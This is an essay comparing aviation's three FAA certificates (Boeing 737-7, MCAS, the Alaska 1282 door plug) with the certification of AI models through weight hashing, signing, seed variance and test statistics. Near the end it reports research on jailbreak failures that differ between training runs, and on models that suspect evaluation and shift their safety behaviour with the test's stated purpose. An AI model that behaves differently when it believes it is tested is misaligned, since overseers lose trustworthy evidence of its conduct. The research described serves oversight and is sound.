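# Certifying the design and certifying the unit: aviation's certificates and AI models whose weights copy perfectly

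## What do aviation's three certificates check, and what is an AI model made of?

Aircraft certification is the legal process by which a government decides that an aircraft is fit to fly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs this process and splits the decision into three certificates. A *type certificate* approves a design and the limits within which crews must operate it. A *production certificate* approves a manufacturer to build duplicates of that design. An *airworthiness certificate* approves one particular aircraft, with its own serial number and owner. Because an aircraft built from a good design can still have a cracked rib or a missing bolt, the FAA approves the design once and then continues to monitor what the factory builds.

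Training a large AI model produces a file of numbers, its *weights*, which a computer can copy a million times without altering a bit. If every copy is exactly the design, a regulator who has approved the design may have nothing left to inspect. That depends on what the aviation certificates examine and on how much of an AI service lies outside the weights.

All three certificates are based on one statute, *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, which is available on OpenJurist. The detailed rules are in Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. The Boeing 737-7, or MAX 7, the smallest member of the 737 MAX family, is a useful example because it went through nearly the whole sequence in 2026.

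### Approving the design

Any interested person may apply for a type certificate, but for an airliner the applicant is the manufacturer. The applicant submits the *type design*, with test reports and calculations, and the FAA must find that the aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured", performs properly and meets the minimum standards in the regulations. Under Part 21, the type design includes the drawings and specifications, the materials and manufacturing processes that give the structure its strength, and the mandatory limits that govern later maintenance. It also includes any other data an inspector would need to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison, which makes it the reference for every unit that follows. If a design doesn't meet a particular rule, the FAA can accept other features that give equivalent safety, but it must still find that nothing about the aircraft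 makes it unsafe for its category.

Before the FAA will test an aircraft, the applicant has to show that it matches its drawings, including the materials, the parts and how workers assembled them. Nobody may then change the aircraft before the test unless the FAA agrees. If an aircraft departs from the drawings, a flight test yields facts about that aircraft but only weak evidence about the design. So *conformity*, the match between a built item and its design, matters from the first prototype, before there is a production line.

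For the 737-7, Boeing (2026) reports more than 1,000 hours of flight and ground testing in a programme that began in 2018. Flight testing revealed a problem in the engine anti-ice system, which Boeing had to redesign. According to the FAA (2026), the engine inlet could overheat and weaken the structure around it. Type certification exists to find this kind of fault, a *design defect*. Better workmanship would not have prevented it, because a design defect is present in every unit that conforms to the design.

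The FAA approved the 737-7 on August 3, 2026, through an amended type certificate, because the aircraft is a variant of a type the agency had approved long before. Part 21 requires a new certificate only when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat substantially the whole investigation. Otherwise, the applicant shows that the change and the areas it affects comply with the regulations.

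At this stage, the FAA has examined a design and a few aircraft built to it, so it cannot know what a mechanic will do on a night shift two years later.

### Approving the factory

On the same day, the FAA updated Boeing's production limitation record, the part of a production certificate that lists the models its holder may build. Eligibility for a production certificate is narrower than for a type certificate, because the applicant must already hold the type certificate, a supplemental type certificate covering a modification, or a licence to use either.

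The statute has the FAA authorise the production of "a duplicate" of the approved aircraft once it finds that the duplicate "will conform" to the type certificate. In OpenJurist's text, the FAA must inspect a duplicate and may also require tests of it. The verb is in the future tense because nearly all the aircraft that the certificate will cover do not exist yet, so the finding is mostly a forecast about a process. The law also uses "duplicate" loosely. Two 737s off the same line differ in thousands of small ways but count as duplicates if the differences stay within what the approved design allows, whereas two copies of a file of weights are identical.

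Since the FAA is making a forecast, it examines how the manufacturer controls production. The manufacturer names an accountable manager with authority over all production, and describes in a manual the quality system that will keep every aircraft in line with the design. The eCFR lists fifteen items that this system must contain. The factory needs procedures to ensure that only current, approved drawings are in use, that suppliers' parts meet its requirements and that measuring tools stay calibrated. It must identify and segregate parts that fail inspection, and make discarded ones unusable. Another item covers "quality escapes", which are products found not to conform after they have left the quality system. FAA staff audit all this before they issue the certificate and may inspect again at any time.

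Such an audit can catch a factory's tendency to produce *unit defects*. A unit defect is a fault that makes one unit differ from its approved design, such as a hole in the wrong place or a part from a bad batch. The audit is unlikely to catch a design defect, because the auditor takes the design as given.

Production approval is closely tied to the place and the process, as Boeing's newest assembly line shows. Boeing had built all its 737s in Renton, Washington, since 1970, and in 2026 it opened a second site for them about 40 miles away in Everett, with new people and a new building. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the FAA had added the 737 to the production certificate for Everett by late November. Boeing still could not deliver aircraft from the new line until it passed the last stages of an FAA audit.

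Part 21 lets the holder of a type certificate start building without a production certificate, but the FAA then does, one aircraft at a time, much of what it would otherwise leave to the factory. The manufacturer makes every product available for inspection and signs a statement that it conforms and is in a condition for safe operation. It also flight-tests each aircraft under an approved procedure, partly to check that the aircraft has the same range and degree of control as the prototype. Each ordinary aircraft engine gets a test run with at least five hours at its maximum continuous power. On its *Production Certificates* page, the FAA warns that it has limited staff for this work, that approvals may come late, and that it will normally stop its inspections six months after issuing the type certificate. This is probably bearable for a firm that builds a handful of light aircraft, but it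 would be unworkable for a line that turns out dozens of airliners a month. Under a production certificate, the FAA studies the manufacturer's process closely so that it no longer has to study every product.

### Approving the individual aircraft

The registered owner of the aircraft, or the owner's agent, files the third application. Under the statute, the FAA must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and, after inspection, that it is in condition for safe operation.

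Conformity is whether an aircraft matches its approved design documents, and condition is its physical state now. The two nearly coincide on a new aircraft, and people tend to confuse them. An aircraft that left the factory exactly to the drawings and then stood beside the sea for six years may still have every approved part in its approved place, but its wing may be too corroded to fly. If an owner has fitted a sturdy, well-made seat that no regulator ever approved, the aircraft is in good condition but fails on conformity.

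Both tests still apply after delivery. The certificate passes to the next owner with the aircraft, but it stays valid only while mechanics maintain and alter the aircraft according to the regulations. A used aircraft that needs a new certificate must match an approved design, comply with any *airworthiness directives* (the FAA's binding orders to correct an unsafe condition), and pass an inspection of its present condition. Perfect copying is clearly relevant to the first test, which checks that a unit matches its design, but much less relevant to the second, which checks the unit's condition.

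A manufacturer with a production certificate needs to do little more for the third approval, the airworthiness certificate. Under the eCFR's text, it is entitled to that certificate "without further showing", though the FAA may inspect the aircraft. The main checks happen earlier, at the manufacturer's own inspection stations and on the test flight that its quality system must include. This arrangement relies heavily on the manufacturer's honesty, and the statute sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each nonconforming aircraft that a manufacturer knowingly presents.

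*Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the first 737-7 for an airline was undergoing final inspections before receiving its airworthiness certificate, with delivery to Southwest Airlines possible from December 14. Four months after the design was approved, Southwest still could not fly the aircraft.

### One fault in every aircraft, one fault in one aircraft

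Two Boeing accident investigations show the difference between the kinds of defect better than any definition.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the 737 MAX that could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's engines, which are larger and sit further forward than on older 737s, changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. The original version read that angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and it could activate repeatedly. If the sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, then pushed it down again after the pilots corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total, according to ch-aviation.

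Every 737 MAX then in service had the same logic, because the approved design required it. An inspector who compared the flight-control software on either aircraft with the type design would have found a match. (The software copies perfectly from one aircraft to the next, and aviation has separate standards for approving it.) The Lion Air aircraft also had a unit fault. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the aircraft's replacement sensor. A large fleet will have a bad sensor sooner or later, and an airliner ought to survive one, but the logic shared by the whole fleet made this one so dangerous.

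The fix had to apply to every MAX. Regulators grounded the whole fleet, Boeing rewrote the software to compare both sensors and to limit how often and how strongly it could act, and the FAA approved the change for the design as a whole. In 2020 Congress, clearly with that software in mind, also changed the rules for design approval. According to the current text on OpenJurist, the applicant for an airliner's type certificate must give the FAA the details of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical function or changes the flight path or airspeed. The flight manual must also describe any such system.

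The door plug is a different sort of failure. On some 737-9s, a door plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, fills the opening for an emergency exit the airline does not need. On January 5, 2024, one of these plugs tore away from an Alaska Airlines aircraft climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents.

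The approved design requires four bolts to stop the plug from sliding upward, and on this aircraft they were missing. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), workers in the Renton factory opened the plug on September 18, 2023, to allow a repair to some rivets, and nobody made the record that Boeing's procedures required. Someone closed it the next day, when none of the technicians who specialised in the job was at work. Because there was no record of the opening, no quality inspector checked the closure. The aircraft went to Alaska Airlines soon afterwards, and the plug crept upward over the following flights until it came out. Michigan Public (2025) reports that investigators believed even one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout, and that they still did not know who had closed the plug. The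 design therefore had margin to spare on this point, but the aircraft did not conform to it.

That makes the door plug a unit defect, though the NTSB did not treat it as one worker's lapse. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* identifies the probable cause as Boeing's failure to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the parts-removal process correctly. The board also faulted the FAA, whose audits and surveillance had not made Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" nonconformance in that process. This is a failure at the level of the production certificate, and it could have caused other defects besides the missing bolts.

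The board's recommendations also make the distinction between design defects and unit defects a little less clear. One of the 19 new recommendations is to certify a design change that ensures the plug closes completely after someone has opened it, and then to fit that change to every aircraft with such plugs. The old design was safe if workers followed it, but it allowed a plug without bolts to look closed and stay in place for weeks. Designers can make unit defects more or less likely, so they may deserve some of the blame for a bad unit. I would still keep the distinction, because it determines where to look first.

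### Who signs the certificate now

Boeing can issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Through its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets approved companies carry out some of its certification work, and an independent unit inside Boeing represents the agency. The FAA stopped letting this unit issue certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has been allowed to issue them for every new aircraft of both families (FAA, 2026). Johnsson and Ostrower write of the first 737-7 getting its certificate from the FAA, which could mean either the agency itself or Boeing's unit acting in its name.

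The alternating weeks made a rough experiment. Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable production quality findings whichever side issued the certificates. This is decent evidence that Boeing's people were no more lenient than the government's, but weaker evidence about faults that both would miss, such as the one in the door plug. Only the FAA issued 737 MAX certificates from 2019 until 2025, so the Alaska Airlines aircraft got its certificate from the regulator in 2023. By the final inspection, cabin panels cover the place where the bolts should be. The inspector sees a finished aircraft and a stack of records, and in this case the relevant record did not exist. A conformity check at this stage could not have caught the MCAS problem either, whoever issued the certificate.

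### One request through an AI service

An AI service also has more parts than its design file, and they are easiest to see by following a single request. Suppose a passenger asks the assistant on an airline's website to move a Friday flight to Saturday.

Long before that, a developer trains a model. The model consists of an *architecture*, which is a fixed plan of arithmetic, and *weights*, which are the numbers used in that plan. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, first to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of examples, and later to make its answers useful. Large models have billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion. No engineer picks them by hand, and nobody can read the model's behaviour from them the way an engineer reads a drawing. When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file.

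Before the passenger's sentence reaches the model, the airline's software puts a *system prompt* in front of it. This is a set of standing instructions from the service's operator that the passenger normally never sees. It might include the airline's rules on fare differences and an instruction to refer complaints to a person. The software then sends the combined text to an *endpoint*, a network address where a provider offers a running model.

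Behind the endpoint is the *serving stack*. This is the hardware, the numerical code that does the arithmetic on it, a scheduler that groups requests from many customers to keep the processors busy, and the settings that govern the output. The stack cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into numbers. Then comes *inference*, the running of a trained model on new input. The numbers pass through layer after layer of the model, and most of the work in each layer is multiplication by the weights, which stay fixed throughout. At the end the model has a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving stack commonly converts the scores to probabilities with this formula:

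p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first would have a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights. The stack draws one token according to these odds, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next, so a reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 runs.

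The weights that do this work may differ slightly from the ones the developer saved. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and at that size a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes of memory. *Quantization* means storing or computing the numbers at lower precision to save memory and cost. At 4 bits each, the same model needs about 35 gigabytes, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so quantization rounds each weight to the nearest one available. If those values are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.25. Each change is trivial, but only testing can show how 70 billion of them together affect the model's answers.

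The airline's model probably first outputs a request, in an agreed format, to search the passenger's bookings. The model cannot run the search itself. A program around it reads the request, checks whether the assistant has permission, queries the booking system, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This program is *scaffolding*, software that gives a model tools, memory, permissions and repeated attempts. A few rounds later, the scaffolding changes the booking and the passenger receives a confirmation. If the airline had given the assistant permission only to look up bookings, the same weights could have produced the same request for a change, but the scaffolding would have refused it and the flight would have stayed on Friday.

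The *configuration* is everything here besides the weights that affects behaviour, from the precision of the numbers to the permissions in the scaffolding. It often has several owners. In this example, one company trained the model, another may run it on its own hardware at a precision it chooses, and the airline wrote the system prompt and the scaffolding. The airline can rewrite that prompt at any time without telling the company that trained the model.

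## What is left to inspect when every copy of a model is identical?

Regulators inspect individual aircraft because a factory can start from a sound design and still make mistakes, as the Renton factory did when it delivered a 737-9 without four of its bolts. The argument for dropping unit checks for AI is that copies of a weights file are identical, or differ so rarely that an error is easy to catch, so an inspector who compares a copy with the approved model has nothing to find. On this view, the production and airworthiness certificates have no useful equivalent for AI, and a regulator needs only to approve the design.

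This can fairly be called the collapse argument, since it collapses three certificates into one. It rests on the unstated assumption that the weights are the design.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took much the same view of software in medical devices in 2002, when its *General Principles of Software Validation* stated, "Software manufacturing consists of reproduction that can be easily verified." The agency explains that anyone can make thousands of copies that work exactly like the original program, and that the hard part is getting the original to meet its specifications. That passage still stands, as later FDA guidance replaced only the section on software that manufacturers use in production and quality control.

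The FDA reasoned that nearly all software faults come from design and development, so manufacturers should control development even more tightly than they do for hardware. The agency accepted the premises of the collapse argument but concluded that scrutiny should move to an earlier stage, not that software needs less oversight.

Unit checks exist mostly because manufacturing varies, but they also cover an aircraft's physical condition. The FDA's guidance states that software does not wear out, although the disks that hold it do. If a stored bit decays, the file no longer matches the approved file. A file of weights has no condition apart from its content, so a single comparison with the approved file checks both conformity and condition.

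### Copying a trillion weights

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes 2 bytes, or 16 bits. The file is then 1.6 × 10^13 bits long, which is 2 terabytes. Makers of hard disks publish a rate for read errors that the drive's own error correction cannot repair. Kaese (2023), in *What’s behind the most important HDD specifications?*, gives this rate for data-centre drives as one error in every 10^15 bits read, or one every 125 terabytes. The expected number of errors in reading the file once is

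1.6 × 10^13 / 10^15 = 0.016

which means that about one copy in 60 would contain an error if nobody checked. For the drives in ordinary PCs, Kaese's figure is ten times worse, and about one copy in seven would be bad.

The one-in-60 figure overstates the danger somewhat, because a drive normally reports a sector it cannot read, and the copying program then stops or tries again. A Seagate manual for a family of enterprise drives lists fewer than one unrecoverable sector per 10^15 bits, and fewer than one sector silently "corrected" to the wrong content per 10^21 bits. At the second rate, about one copy in 60 million would contain an error that the drive did not report.

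Bits can also change outside the disk, as a file passes through memory, network equipment and several layers of software. Partridge (2020) sees reason to believe that some network errors get past CRC-32, a short check value that network hardware uses to detect damaged data. CRC-32 catches any single burst of errors shorter than 32 bits, but it may miss errors on a very noisy connection. Some transfer services add their own check. Globus, which moves large scientific datasets, can detect corruption anywhere between the source storage and the destination storage, according to *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025). Partridge reports that only about half of the file transfers at the US Department of Energy used it. The true rate of bad copies probably lies between the two disk figures, and it depends heavily on who copies the file and how.

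The damage from one wrong bit depends on which bit it is. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.237 changes it by about 0.001, which would have a negligible effect in a model with a trillion weights. Flipping the bit that most affects the number's scale turns the same weight into a 38-digit number, which could easily ruin the model's output.

A *cryptographic hash* catches both. It is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint, and changing one bit anywhere in the file changes about half of those bits. A random copying error has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of leaving the fingerprint unchanged. The developer publishes the hash of the approved file, and the operator computes the hash of the copy. Matching hashes mean the files are bit-identical for any practical purpose. If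 the hashes differ, the operator throws the copy away and makes another.

Reading 2 terabytes of weights at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, and several processors can share the work. Aircraft inspectors have no equivalent, because no single measurement covers every bolt, rivet and wire.

### Signing the file

An attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it, so a hash is only as trustworthy as its source. Developers deal with this by *signing* the model. The developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the model's hashes. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

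*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published the format in June 2025. A signing program lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list. It stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged. To verify the model, a program first checks the signature on the list, then recomputes each file's hash and rejects the model if any hash differs from the listed value.

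The list covers more than the weights because a model needs other files to run. One of them is the tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens. A check on the weights alone would miss a wrong tokenizer, which would give the model the wrong numbers and could make it produce nonsense even if the weights were copied perfectly.

Some developers already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models with the same tool NVIDIA uses, although its *Signature verification* page labels the feature experimental.

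People can easily read too much into a signature, which can carry several kinds of claim. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, sorts these claims by what the signer vouches for. An *integrity* claim ties a model to a particular hash, a *provenance* claim records the process and inputs that produced it, and a *property* claim attributes some quality to it, such as a test score. In aviation terms, an integrity claim is about conformity, a provenance claim resembles the factory's build records, and a property claim belongs with the evidence for a type certificate.

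For all of them, the signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI warns that signing does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If the developer's test was poor, signing the result does not make it more reliable.

### What remains of production control

An easy check is therefore enough to confirm that the copies are identical, and the collapse argument is right on that point. Some of an aircraft factory's quality work still applies to models, but much of it has no counterpart, because copying involves no measuring tools to calibrate or suppliers' rivets to test.

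Someone has to make sure that the file everyone copies is the right one. A training run normally saves many *checkpoints*, which are versions of the weights from different points in training. They have the same size and format and differ only in their numbers. If an employee picks a checkpoint from before the last round of safety training, computes its hash and signs it, every later hash and signature check will succeed and every customer will receive the wrong model. The equivalent mistake in an aircraft factory is building from an outdated drawing.

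The file also needs a chain of custody. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, point out that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it, and that nothing on public model-sharing sites indicates that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended. A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. If an insider alters the weights after training and the company signs them at publication, the altered version will pass verification. CoSAI therefore wants developers to sign as early as possible, ideally when the training process creates the file, and again at publication. It wants users to verify as late as possible, ideally just before a program loads the model from disk into memory.

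Anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new examples) or quantizes it creates a different file, and CoSAI expects that person to issue a new signature. A matching hash can show that the file is unchanged, but a mismatch doesn't show how much the change matters, since it could result from a single flipped bit or a complete replacement of the model.

Checks on stored files also don't cover the model once it is running. Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft, a proposal for a technical standard, that OpenSSF's signing tools cover model files at rest but not a running model's outputs. An inspector with access to the disk can confirm the identity of the weights in minutes, but this is much harder for an inspector who can only send questions to a remote service.

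An inspector can also check the record of which version runs on which device. Based on the FDA's recall figures, this record seems to deserve more attention than the copying. The agency analysed 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those 242, or 79%, the defect was introduced by a change the manufacturer made after first producing and distributing the software. The devices presumably received faithful copies of a defective update. The manufacturer then needs to know which devices have the bad version, and the regulator needs to know whether the correction has reached them.

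Aircraft have serial numbers and registered owners, which are the beginnings of such a record, but a file of weights has neither. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can keep a complete list of the copies, but nobody can keep one after a developer lets the public download the weights.

These tasks still need to be done, but they look more like record-keeping than manufacturing. A regulator could probably cover most of them by periodically auditing the developer's release process, without examining every copy.

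### Whether the weights are the design

The discussion so far has treated the approved file as the design and each copy as a unit. There is a reasonable case for separating design from unit differently.

Engineers write an aircraft's type design, but people write an AI model's *training recipe* rather than its weights. The recipe consists of the architecture, the choice of training data, the code, the sequence of training stages and the settings that govern how fast the weights change. Computers then carry out the recipe, perhaps for months, to produce the weights. On this view, the recipe corresponds to the drawings, the training run to the factory, and the finished weights to one aircraft, so all the copies in service are copies of a single unit.

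If that is the better description, the collapse argument is about the wrong stage. Copying introduces no variation, but there may still be something to inspect, because the developer built the product earlier, by training the model. The question is then whether two training runs of the same recipe give the same product.

Researchers can test this because most training recipes involve randomness. A number called the *seed* determines the model's random starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. If researchers train twice and change only the seed, they get two units built from the same design.

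### Two runs of one recipe

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on the standard test. Nothing in the process then favours the model that will behave well elsewhere, and accidents such as the random seed determine which model it returns.

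Their clearest demonstration used ResNet-50, a well-known design for a program that recognises objects in photographs. They trained it 50 times with different seeds. On ordinary photographs the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points, so by the usual test the 50 models were interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pixelation hurt some models much more than others, and a model's score on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated ones.

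D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten versions that differed only in the random start of their final training stage varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. They also ran the main training of the language model BERT five times and the final stage 20 times on each result, producing 100 models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. But they differed in how closely their choices followed the actual share of women in different occupations, a shortcut that the sentences did not call for. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

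If a factory's products all passed the acceptance test but then differed this much in service, both the factory and the test would be at fault.

These experiments are from 2020, and BERT is very different from a modern assistant. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs of models that generate text, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was mostly stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and went through the same phases of learning at about the same time.

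Their individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it settled at about 0.5. If chance alone would make two models agree on a quarter of the questions, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62% of them. Some of the disagreement surely comes from guessing, because models this small often don't know the answer, but the result still shows that models with the same average score can differ on many individual questions.

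Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers with clearly worse scores. In both, the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, jumped during training, and statistics of the weights departed from the normal pattern long before the scores fell. These two runs are the closest examples in this research to a unit defect in aviation, because the recipe was sound and eight other runs at that size turned out well. An inspector with access to the training records could have spotted them.

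Newer work also finds that average scores hardly change between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of one recipe, though scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points. Even a small spread can matter when developers compare models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one fine-tuning recipe was repeated with new seeds, the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance behind the error bars researchers usually quote. An ordinary error bar on a model's test score therefore describes the uncertainty about that one file and does not cover what the next run of the recipe would score.

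*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety behaviour. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that the model will not refuse it. The researchers started with 75 models of a billion weights each, trained on 25 different collections of text with three seeds per collection. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the refusal rates matched from prompt to prompt.

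| What the two models share | Average correlation of refusal rates |
|---|---|
| The same main training run, with safety examples in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the text nor the run | 0.779 |

Two runs on the same text were hardly more alike in which prompts they failed on than two runs on different text. The choice of text had more effect on how often a model failed to refuse overall, accounting for about 49% of the variance between models. The particular run accounted for another 32% and the order of the safety examples for the rest, though all these figures have wide margins of error. A developer who controls the recipe therefore has a fair amount of control over how often a model fails, but little over which prompts it fails on.

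Fixing the seed does not solve this. Chang and colleagues repeated one training run twice from bit-identical starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The resulting models matched the original, and each other, at only 0.844 on average. Graphics processors do not always do arithmetic in exactly the same way, and over a long run the tiny differences apparently grow into different models. So an inspector cannot check whether a file came from an approved recipe by rerunning the recipe and comparing hashes, because an honest developer would fail that test.

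All of this research used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the variation may shrink with size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smaller models' predictions did not. The models agreed less on rare words and words that carry meaning, such as nouns, than on common words and words like "the". These results give some reason to expect closer agreement between very large models, at least on ordinary text.

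Nobody is likely to settle the matter by experiment soon, because it would cost so much. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained a model of seven billion weights ten times, at about 15,000 processor-hours per run. Some current models are more than a hundred times that size, and a company that has paid for one successful run has little reason to pay for nine more just to see how the resulting models differ.

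### What the regulator would approve

If the weights are the design, the regulator approves one particular file, which it can identify by its hash, and the approval covers every copy. A new training run produces a new design, which needs its own approval even if the same team follows the same recipe on the same machines. The results on refusals support this requirement, though some developers would find it harsh. A finding that one model refuses a certain prompt is only moderate evidence that another model trained the same way will refuse it.

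For the 737-7, Boeing used a shortcut, an amended certificate for a changed design. This would be hard to use for a model after a new training run, because practically every weight has a different value and no one can identify a part of the file that stayed the same.

If the recipe is the design, the regulator approves the recipe and then inspects each run as a unit. But it is unclear what the inspector should compare the unit with. A drawing might give the diameter of a hole and how far it may stray, but a training recipe specifies the process in detail without setting tolerances for the resulting behaviour. The inspector could catch some failed runs by looking for sudden jumps in the loss. To find out whether the model behaves acceptably, she would have to test it against the requirements themselves, which is what a regulator does when it approves a design. For technical reasons, D'Amour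 and colleagues similarly want developers to test explicitly for any required behaviour that the standard test does not guarantee.

In American aviation rules, the type design is the reference for judging later aircraft, which offers a way to choose between the two readings. A training recipe is a poor reference, whereas a copy can be checked against a file of weights down to the last bit. For certification, then, it makes more sense to treat the weights as the design and training as part of designing. On this point, the collapse argument holds for copies of the weights.

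Because nobody can read a model's design, a regulator has to rely very largely on tests of the finished model. The FDA warned in 2002 that testing alone usually cannot establish that software is complete and correct, and that manufacturers also need a structured, documented development process. The warning applies more strongly to weights, since a reviewer can read ordinary program code. The training recipe and the records of the training run therefore still matter to the regulator as evidence about the design. An auditor would have good reason to ask what data went into the model, which checkpoint the developer chose and why, and whether anything odd happened during training.

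Treating each training run as a unit could still help a developer that retrains the same model every few weeks, because a full design approval might take longer than the model stays in service. The regulator could instead approve the training recipe and a fixed set of release tests, then let the developer release any run that passes, much as a production certificate lets Boeing deliver aircraft without a fresh investigation of each one. The release tests would have to cover the behaviours that differ between runs. Average benchmark scores would be nearly useless for this because they hardly differ from run to run.

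## What changes for testing and failure when all copies share the same defects?

A factory test flight is evidence mainly about the aircraft flown, so the manufacturer has to fly each one it builds. A developer can test one copy of an AI model and apply the result to every other copy in the same configuration, because they all run the same weights. The developer can also save time by spreading the test over a thousand copies and counting every run as a test of one product. No aircraft maker could afford a million test flights, but a million runs is a modest test for a service that handles a billion requests a day.

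### What a million clean runs prove

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of runs, and the developer tests it on *n* independent runs. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)^n

A clean result becomes less likely as *p* increases, so statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which it would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the *rule of three*. After a million runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

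A limit of 3 failures per million runs still allows 3,000 failures a day at a billion runs a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean runs, or three days of the service's entire traffic. The true failure rate may be far below the limit, but a million runs are too few to show that. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 4.7 per million.

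The calculation also holds only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in service. Suppose one request in a thousand is in a language the test left out, and the model fails on 1% of those requests. A million clean runs in other languages would not detect these failures, but the service would produce 10,000 of them a day, over three times the calculated maximum.

The runs also need to be independent. Trying 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each gives much weaker evidence than trying a million different prompts, because a model that handles a prompt well once will probably handle it well again. The limit also rises if the program that grades the answers misses failures. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in a million. If an operator changes the configuration after the test, the million runs are evidence about a different product from the one in use, though possibly a very similar one.

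Malicious users look for inputs that the tests missed, so a model's failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide to how it will perform against them. A jailbreak that works on one copy will work about as well on all the others.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so their test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models responded when a long task ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable situations from real use, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that a model will behave well in the test and badly afterwards.

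Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. These tests made the models look worse than they were in service. That is better than the reverse, but a score that depends on the model's guess about the test's purpose is unreliable.

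### The same average with a much wider spread

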